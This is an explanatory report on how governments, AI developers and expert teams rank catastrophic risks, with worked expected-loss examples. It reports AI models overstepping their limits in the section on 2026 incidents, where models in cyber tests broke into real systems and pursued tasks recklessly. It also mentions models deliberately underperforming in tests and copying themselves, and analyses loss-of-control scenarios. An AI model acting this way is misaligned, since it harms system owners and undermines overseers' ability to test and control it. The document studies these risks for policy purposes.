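In 2019 the death estimates for the two scenarios differed by a factor of 4,100, and no scenario covered the range between them. Covid-19, which was not influenza, killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens had called a new respiratory disease likely but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further, and the figure of 200 deaths did not reflect that warning.

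The inquiry listed reliance on a single scenario as the first of five major flaws. Another was that officials took the influenza death toll as given and planned to cope with it instead of preventing the disease from spreading. They also paid too little attention to knock-on effects, to long-term risks and vulnerable people, and to whether the country had what it would need, such as testing and contact tracing.

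The entries also gave false assurance. For years the assessments stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed. The Welsh government's own risk register for 2019 covered every kind of emergency with the phrase "disruption event". The head of the Welsh civil service later admitted that such entries were too general. An entry for "the evolving impact of AI" could give the same false assurance unless someone checks that a plan exists.

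Single worst cases are particularly unsuitable for AI catastrophes, because officials discard highly unlikely versions, which may hold most of the expected loss. Suppose an accident with an AI agent could take three forms over the next five years:

| Version | Probability | Deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital systems fail for a day | 10% | 20 | 2 |
| Power fails for two weeks | 2% | 5,000 | 100 |
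| Damage spreads to many countries | 0.1% | 5 million | 5,000 |

An official who considers the third version too unlikely would choose the second as the reasonable worst case, which leaves out 98% of the expected deaths. The inquiry recommended setting out several scenarios, "up to and beyond the reasonable worst case". A team assessing AI threats likewise needs to include all three versions.

*Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report published before the inquiry, argued more broadly that the government spent too much time reacting to emergencies and too little preparing for extreme risks.

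The government has changed parts of this approach. It updates its classified assessment several times a year, and the 2026 register plans for "disease X", an unknown pathogen, instead of assuming influenza. Officials acknowledge that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than the 50% in the scenario. Some risks have several scenarios, such as separate ones for flooding from the sea, rivers and rain. But the assessment is still based on reasonable worst-case scenarios, and the UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) likewise creates one for each health risk.

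### Longer and shorter horizons in the United States

American intelligence agencies use an even shorter period. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) focuses on the most direct and serious threats of the next year, though it can also include problems where early attention could prevent something worse later. It covers AI together with quantum computing under technological challenges.

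The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which RAND researchers wrote for the Department of Homeland Security, covers six hazards that could do damage on a global scale: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. It lists AI as a separate hazard, which the UK's system does not. The assessment was required by a 2022 law, which called for estimates covering the next 30 years.

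The length of the period assessed can determine whether a danger looks worth preparing for. A catastrophe with a steady 0.5% chance a year has a 1% chance over two years and a 14% chance over 30. The two-year period suits decisions about emergency staff and supplies, while the 30-year period is better for research that may take a decade to produce results, including much of the research on controlling AI.

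### How AI developers choose what to track

Developers control a cause of the danger, so their question is which abilities to watch for in their models. OpenAI has published unusually explicit criteria. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company tracks a danger only if it meets five conditions:

- Plausible: someone can identify a route from advanced AI to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can show how close a model is to the relevant ability.
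- Severe: the harm could include thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: people couldn't have caused it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

In that version, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. OpenAI put several other dangers into a research category without thresholds, including models that copy themselves and models that deliberately underperform in tests.

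The second condition, that a danger be measurable, could distort priorities. A company can't set a testable threshold for a danger it can't test for, but that danger could still be large. The lack of a test may even be a reason for more concern, since nobody would notice when a model gained the ability. A reader can check for this distortion by asking which dangers failed the conditions only because they couldn't be measured. OpenAI's research category provides part of the answer.

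The last condition leaves out gradual harm, much as the UK keeps chronic risks off its matrix. The severity condition also treats thousands of deaths as equal to hundreds of billions of dollars, which implies very roughly $100 million per death. The scale in the Delphi study of 24 AI risks implied $100,000. A thousandfold difference in the dollar value assigned to a death can therefore make two lists differ, even if the people who wrote them agree on every probability.

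Google DeepMind's researchers analyse the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identify the minimum ability the model would need to contribute to that harm. They call this minimum a "critical capability level". The method resembles a risk model without the probabilities, and it makes the reasoning easier to challenge, because a critic can point to a route to harm that needs less ability than the company assumed.

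The 2025 versions of the companies' published lists overlapped but did not match. The last column gives the European Union's code of practice from July 2025.

| Danger | OpenAI (April) | Anthropic (May) | Google DeepMind (September) | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | Under study | Threshold | Must assess |
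| AI that speeds up AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Not one of the four named risks |
| Harmful manipulation | Not tracked | Not tracked | Threshold | Must assess |
| Loss of control | Partly, as research | No separate threshold | Exploratory threshold | Must assess |

Every company included biological and chemical weapons. The companies disagreed about manipulation, which OpenAI tracked as "persuasion" in its first framework and then dropped. Agreement among companies is only moderate evidence that they have chosen well, because their researchers read the same papers and often move from one company to another.

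### What the EU code adds

The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four named risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other similarly serious risks. A company can't leave out manipulation just because it lacks a good test for it.

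For each risk, the company writes scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides in advance what level of risk it will accept. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. It also has to report serious incidents, within as little as two days if a model helps cause serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

The code comes closer to measuring expected loss than the companies' own thresholds, because companies following it estimate both probability and severity. But they can express these estimates in words or on a matrix, which could hide large differences in probability.

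### A threshold is not a ranking

A ranking puts dangers in order, while a threshold applies to one danger and triggers action when crossed. Suppose a model has crossed the thresholds for both biological weapons and cyberattacks. Its developer estimates a 0.1% yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people and a 10% yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 100, so the expected deaths per year are 1,000 and 10. The thresholds trigger safeguards against both attacks, but they don't show which one the developer should spend its next million dollars on.

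These thresholds also measure only a model's capability, which is one factor in the danger. If two companies release equally capable models and one model has a hundred times as many users, both cross the same threshold, although the more widely used model may help far more attackers.

Still, thresholds have an advantage for dangers this uncertain. A company may not know whether the yearly chance of a biological attack is 0.1% or 1%, but it can test whether its model helps novices with laboratory work. It can also decide beforehand what to do if the test is inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied stronger safeguards to the model.

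A threshold works only if somebody applies it honestly and in time. The developer usually judges its own model, so outside tests help. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported OpenAI's decision to give both models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". The tests had no active defenders, so they are better evidence of the models' ability than of how often real attacks would succeed.

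### Break-ins that nobody ordered

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Google and Meta also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

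Developers had been right to watch for hacking ability, but they had written their cyber thresholds mainly with malicious users in mind. Nobody had asked these models to attack a real company, so safeguards that refuse requests from criminals would not have stopped the models.

The UK's method would also struggle with a model that treats a real break-in as an exercise. Officials judge an attack partly by the attacker's intent, and this model has no clear intent to harm anyone. If they called the break-in an accident, they would estimate its likelihood over five years from very few past cases. A team can avoid this problem by asking how often an event might happen before classifying it as an attack or an accident.

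For ranking scenarios, a few such cases are strong evidence that the first step of a loss-of-control scenario can happen. If one forecaster had given a 2% chance of at least one break-in of this kind in 2026 and another had given 20%, the event would favour the second forecaster by ten to one. Four incidents at one company provide less than four times as much evidence as one, because they had a common cause.

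The incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, since none of them became one. Suppose there are ten break-ins a year. If one in 10,000 leads to a disaster, the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.1%. If one in 100 does, the chance is almost 10%. Counting break-ins helps estimate how often they happen, but the ranking depends at least as much on the fraction that lead to disaster. Near-miss reports, which the UK government is now considering, would be most useful if they recorded what stopped each incident from getting worse.

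The 2026 break-ins came to light in cybersecurity tests. A novice's near success at making a pathogen at home would not be as visible. Moving cyberattacks above pathogens because of these incidents would partly reflect how much easier cyberattacks are to observe.

### When a developer's report is too reassuring

Anthropic also publishes risk reports on its models, and outsiders can check them against later evidence. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR, which had access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the change, and said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

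An error like that can affect the ranking of every danger that depends on future abilities. Suppose a type of attack becomes possible once models reach a certain level, and then has a 2% chance of happening each year. If a team expects models to reach that level in four years, it will estimate a 2% chance of an attack within five. If progress is twice as fast and models reach that level in two years, the chance is 5.9%, which is in a higher band on the UK's scale.

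Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. On 10 November the company said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. Counting expected progress makes the threshold more cautious, since the company doesn't have to wait for the danger to arrive, but also harder to check, since outsiders would need to see the forecasts. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

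One criticised report can't show whether developers generally understate risk. Finding out would require comparing the predictions in many reports with later events, including cases where a company was too pessimistic. A team that uses developers' reports in its own ranking can start on a small scale by recording each forecast with its date, such as "no model will be able to break into a defended network unaided before 2028", and trusting the source less if too many prove wrong.

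## Ranking three scenarios and checking whether the order holds

A risk matrix ranked the attack on a water system, the engineered pathogen and loss of control in the opposite order to a ranking by expected deaths. A team can do better by combining the best-supported steps: independent estimates, averaging and an anonymous exchange of reasons. The water attack then clearly ranks last, but the order of the other two depends mostly on one uncertain estimate.

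### From private estimates to an order

Suppose the death tolls are fixed at 2,000 for the water attack, 1 million for the pathogen and 100 million for loss of control. This time nobody knows the probabilities, so the team asks five experts how likely each scenario is within ten years. All the numbers are invented.

1. Each expert privately writes down three probabilities and the reasons for them.
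2. A facilitator checks the answers for coherence by also asking for the chance that at least one of the three scenarios happens. An expert who answers 10%, 2% and 0.5% can't give less than 10% or more than 12.5% for this.
3. The facilitator calculates the median and the mean for each scenario.
4. The experts read each other's reasons, without names.
5. They privately estimate the probabilities again.
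6. The facilitator records the lowest, median and highest answers.
7. The team multiplies the probabilities by the death tolls and ranks the scenarios.

The exchange in step 4 is most useful when it uncovers a misunderstanding. Suppose the fifth expert first gave loss of control a 15% chance, but was counting any AI system that escapes its developer's control, even if it kills nobody. After rereading the definition, the expert lowers the estimate to 5%. If nobody else changes their answer, the mean falls from 3.3% to 1.3%, while the median stays at 0.5%. The second estimates are below.

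| | Water system | Pathogen | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Expert 2 | 3% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expert 3 | 8% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Expert 4 | 25% | 3% | 1% |
| Expert 5 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Mean | 12% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

Nobody seems to have tested this exact sequence on rare catastrophes. The sequence is close to the IDEA protocol, though, and averaging helped the UK analysts rank the four tribes more accurately.

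### What the ranges show

The team now calculates expected deaths from the lowest, median and highest probabilities.

| Scenario | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water system | 60 | 200 | 500 |
| Pathogen | 2,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| Loss of control | 1,000 | 500,000 | 5 million |

The water attack comes last in every combination because its highest figure is below the lowest figure for either of the other scenarios. Loss of control ranks above the pathogen in six of the nine combinations of their estimates and below it in the other three, all of which use the lowest probability for loss of control.

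The nine combinations aren't equally likely, so six out of nine doesn't mean there is a 67% chance that loss of control is the larger risk. Someone who is pessimistic about one AI threat may well be pessimistic about the other, so it also helps to compare the answers each expert gave. Four of the five experts rank loss of control first, and Expert 1 ranks the pathogen first.

The team can then work out how far an estimate has to move before the order changes. If the pathogen has a 2% chance, loss of control ranks first as long as its chance is above 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The experts only need to decide whether the chance is above or below 0.02%, even if they disagree on whether it is 0.1% or 5%, and Expert 1 should explain why it would be below. The team should check the death toll in the same way. With a 0.5% chance, loss of control would drop to second place if it killed fewer than 4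 million people.

The team should therefore report two tiers, with loss of control and the pathogen in the upper tier and the water attack in the lower. It can add that loss of control provisionally ranks first unless its ten-year probability is below about 0.02%, a condition that a list numbered one to three would leave out.

### Ranking what to do

The team still doesn't know where to spend its money. Suppose its budget covers one project, which could cut the risk of the water attack by 50%, the pathogen by 20% or loss of control by 1%. At the central estimates, these projects would avert 100, 4,000 and 5,000 expected deaths. Loss of control still ranks first, but its lead over the pathogen shrinks from 25:1 to 5:4.

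If the loss-of-control project cut the risk by only 0.5%, it would avert 2,500 expected deaths and rank below the pathogen project. The two projects tie at 0.8%. Probably no one could measure the effect of safety research precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, so the ranking of actions is much less stable than the ranking of threats.

The choice of average also affects this comparison. With the means, loss of control leads with about 13,200 expected deaths averted, compared with 4,900, and it stays ahead even if the project cuts the risk by only 0.5%. The threats keep the same order under both averages.

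A RAND study, reported in the trade magazine EHS Today, favoured allocating counter-terrorism money this way, by how much risk it would remove. Until officials know how well most measures work, the study accepts dividing some or all of the money in proportion to estimated risk. Proportional division may be sensible for sharing grants among cities, but in the team's case it would give 96% of the budget to loss of control, based on the least certain estimate.

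Comparing actions can also be easier than comparing threats. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) concluded that terrorism and natural disasters were too different to combine in one measure of risk. It described comparing ways to reduce them as more promising, partly because one action can help against several threats. For example, better disease surveillance helps against both a biological attack and a flu pandemic.

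A ranking of threats can hide the value of a project that reduces more than one of them. Suppose better protection against the theft of AI models would cut the pathogen risk by 15% and the loss-of-control risk by 0.5%. It would avert 3,000 expected deaths from the first and 2,500 from the second, or 5,500 in all. That makes it the best project overall, although it is only second best against each threat.

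A team that can fund several projects should choose the best combination of them, as Cox (2009) recommends in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?*. Cox explains that taking projects from the top of the list fails to maximise the benefit when their effects are uncertain but correlated. For instance, two projects against the pathogen might both depend on DNA suppliers cooperating, and both would fail if the suppliers refused.

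Overlap between projects causes a similar problem. Suppose two projects against the pathogen would avert 4,000 and 3,600 expected deaths separately, but only 4,800 together because they stop many of the same attackers. A third project, on loss of control, would avert 3,000. The first and third projects would together avert 7,000 expected deaths, 2,200 more than the top two on the list.

### Whether to study a question first

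The team could pay for research before choosing between the pathogen project and the loss-of-control project. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something first. *A Unified Framework to Prioritize Population and Precision Health Research* (2026) describes how health researchers use it to decide which uncertainties to study first.

Suppose the project on loss of control would cut the risk by either 1.5% or 0.5%, and the team thinks the two are equally likely. It would then avert 7,500 or 2,500 expected deaths, for an average of 5,000. The pathogen project would avert 4,000, so without more information the team should choose the project on loss of control.

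If the team could learn the true effect first, it would choose loss of control when the answer was 1.5% and the pathogen when it was 0.5%. On average it would avert (7,500 + 4,000)/2, or 5,750 expected deaths. The value of the information is

5,750 − 5,000 = 750 expected deaths.

If benefits rise in proportion to spending, the team should be willing to spend up to 13% of its budget to learn the answer. This figure is the value of perfect information, which is an upper bound on what any real study could be worth (*Value of Information*, 2017).

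A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth much less. If it points to 1.5%, the expected benefit of the loss of control project is 0.8 × 7,500 + 0.2 × 2,500, or 6,500, and the team chooses it. If it points to 0.5%, the expected benefit falls to 3,500, and the team switches to the pathogen project, which has an expected benefit of 4,000. The average of 6,500 and 4,000 is 5,250, so the study adds only 250 to the expected number of deaths averted. If the study is right 70% of the time or less, it is worth nothing, because neither result would give the team a good reason to switch.

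Research on the probability of the water attack would have no value for this decision, because the water project would not be the best choice at any of the experts' estimates. Those estimates range from 3% to 25%, which means the project would avert between 30 and 250 expected deaths. *A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research in health* (2019) suggests assuming a deliberately wide range when there are no data. If the value of information is low even with that range, the team can confidently rule out more research on the estimate.

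The Forecasting Research Institute has used a related measure to find informative questions about AI. It interviewed experts to find cruxes about the risk of extinction. Eight superforecasters then estimated how each answer would change their forecasts. By this measure, the average new question resolving in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is promising, but the result depends on eight people's predictions about their own beliefs, and a question can change a belief a lot without changing how a team should spend its budget.

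### Should tiny probabilities decide?

Multiplying probabilities by losses can make a scenario's rank depend on a probability that someone more or less made up. Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario, with a one-in-a-million chance that AI kills all 8 billion people on Earth. It has 8,000 expected deaths, forty times as many as the water attack. But nobody has evidence that could distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, and at one in a billion the scenario would have only eight expected deaths and rank below the water attack.

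The problem gets worse when people count future generations, because the possible loss has no obvious limit. Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for letting ever smaller chances of ever larger stakes determine a decision. For example, in one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the long-run risk of extinction seems almost negligible, yet an ideal planner would still give up a substantial share of consumption to remove it, especially if the planner values the future nearly as much as the present.

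*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* uses similar reasoning to support forecasting research, arguing that even modest gains in information would save a massive number of lives in expectation. That may be true, but one could say the same of almost any project with some chance of preventing extinction, so the argument doesn't help a team choose between such projects.

Ignoring every probability below some cutoff isn't a good solution either. With a cutoff of 0.1%, loss of control counts as a single scenario with a 0.5% chance, but it disappears from the ranking if someone splits it into ten routes with a 0.05% chance each, even though the danger is the same.

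The objection is fairly weak against the team's own ranking, because 0.5% isn't a tiny probability. A more serious worry is that Expert 5 has too much influence, since that one answer accounts for about three-quarters of the mean for loss of control. If the team leaves it out, the mean falls to 0.4%, which still gives 400,000 expected deaths, so loss of control stays in first place. The objection is stronger against the one-in-a-million scenario. The team should list that scenario separately and not consider it for the budget until someone can describe a route to it and find evidence on at least one of the steps.

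### Harms that don't add up in deaths

A team may also have to rank scenarios that do different kinds of harm, such as an AI-aided coup that kills few people. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed deliberative risk ranking for such comparisons. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) explain in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* that most earlier ranking exercises had described risks in widely varying ways, and that nobody had assessed whether the results were valid or reproducible.

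In this method, experts first summarise each risk on a standard sheet, including average deaths per year, the worst single event, environmental damage and how well scientists understand the risk. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks privately. They then rank the types of harm by importance, and the organisers use those answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks. Participants consider why the two rankings differ, agree on a ranking as a group, and then rank the risks privately again.

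Groups using the method tend to agree. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested it on 218 risk managers, who ranked dangers to students at a fictional school. Different groups produced similar rankings even when they disagreed about which harms mattered most, and participants were highly satisfied. Agreement was lower for a set of high-variance risks. *Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) had 23 members of the public rank ten hazards, and again found that agreement rose during the exercise and participants were satisfied. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) repeated the exercise in China with five groups of eight or nine people.

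In 2012, three American groups with 26 members in total used the method to rank ten threats to homeland security. The average correlation between two members' rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group, from 0.44 to 0.54 in another and from 0.15 to 0.54 in the third. But the groups ranked a terrorist nuclear explosion third, first and sixth. They disagreed mostly about how likely it was, and its summary sheet had the widest range of estimates. The likelihood of many AI catastrophes is also hard to estimate.

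Some of the agreement may also have come from deference. People's final rankings were closer to their group's ranking than to their own first ranking, although they said the discussions had encouraged different views.

None of these studies tested whether the rankings were correct. In their *2000 Progress Report*, Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck (2000) planned to judge the method by participants' satisfaction and by agreement between individuals and between groups. These measures are reasonable for the part of a ranking that depends on values, because no outcome can show how many jobs are worth one life, but they are not enough for the part that depends on probabilities.

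*Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) comes closest to testing accuracy. It compared the method with a national survey and found that the method produced better-informed rankings with less evidence of bias. However, even well-informed participants depend on the estimates in the summary sheets. If a sheet understates the chance of a coup by a factor of ten, careful discussion probably won't reveal the error.

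The method also produces only an order. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how the Department of Homeland Security added a step that put the risks on a numerical scale, so officials could see which stood out. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck likewise thought that decision-makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed and disagreed. An AI team could use the method to decide how much different harms matter, and get its probabilities from forecasters and risk models.

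### Reviewing another team's ranking

The National Research Council's 2010 review gives examples of faults to look for. One of the department's toolkits produced threat ratings with four significant figures from experts' rough guesses. The contractors who ran it could estimate the uncertainty in the results, but normally didn't show it to users. Staff at the health department declined to rely on the bioterrorism assessments, partly because they had received only a document and couldn't test how changing the inputs affected the results.

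A reviewer can start with these questions:

- Do all the scenarios cover the same period, and does the team measure their harm in the same way?
- Did the experts first answer privately, and can the reviewer see those answers?
- If someone dissented, did they have different information or make different assumptions?
- Can the reviewer change an input and recalculate the order?
- Are any numbers more precise than the evidence allows?
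- Which estimate decides first place, and how far would it have to move to change the order?
- Did the team rank actions separately from threats, and check whether the actions overlap?
- Has anyone outside the organisation reviewed the work, as the National Academies' *The Path Forward* recommends?

The team should also decide in advance which events will make it rank the scenarios again:

- New evidence moves a deciding estimate past the point where the order changes, such as 0.02% for the probability of loss of control.
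- An AI model does something that the experts had assumed it couldn't do yet.
- An accident or near miss happens that isn't on the list, or that the experts had thought very unlikely.
- Defences improve, or attackers find a way around them.
- Six months pass without any of these events, since many small changes can add up.

New estimates can change what the team should do even if the threats stay in the same order. Suppose DNA suppliers start to screen every order, and the pathogen's probability falls from 2% to 0.5%. The pathogen still ranks second, with 5,000 expected deaths, but the project against it would now avert only 1,000. The project on loss of control would avert at least 2,500, so the team should choose that project and cancel the study of how well it works.
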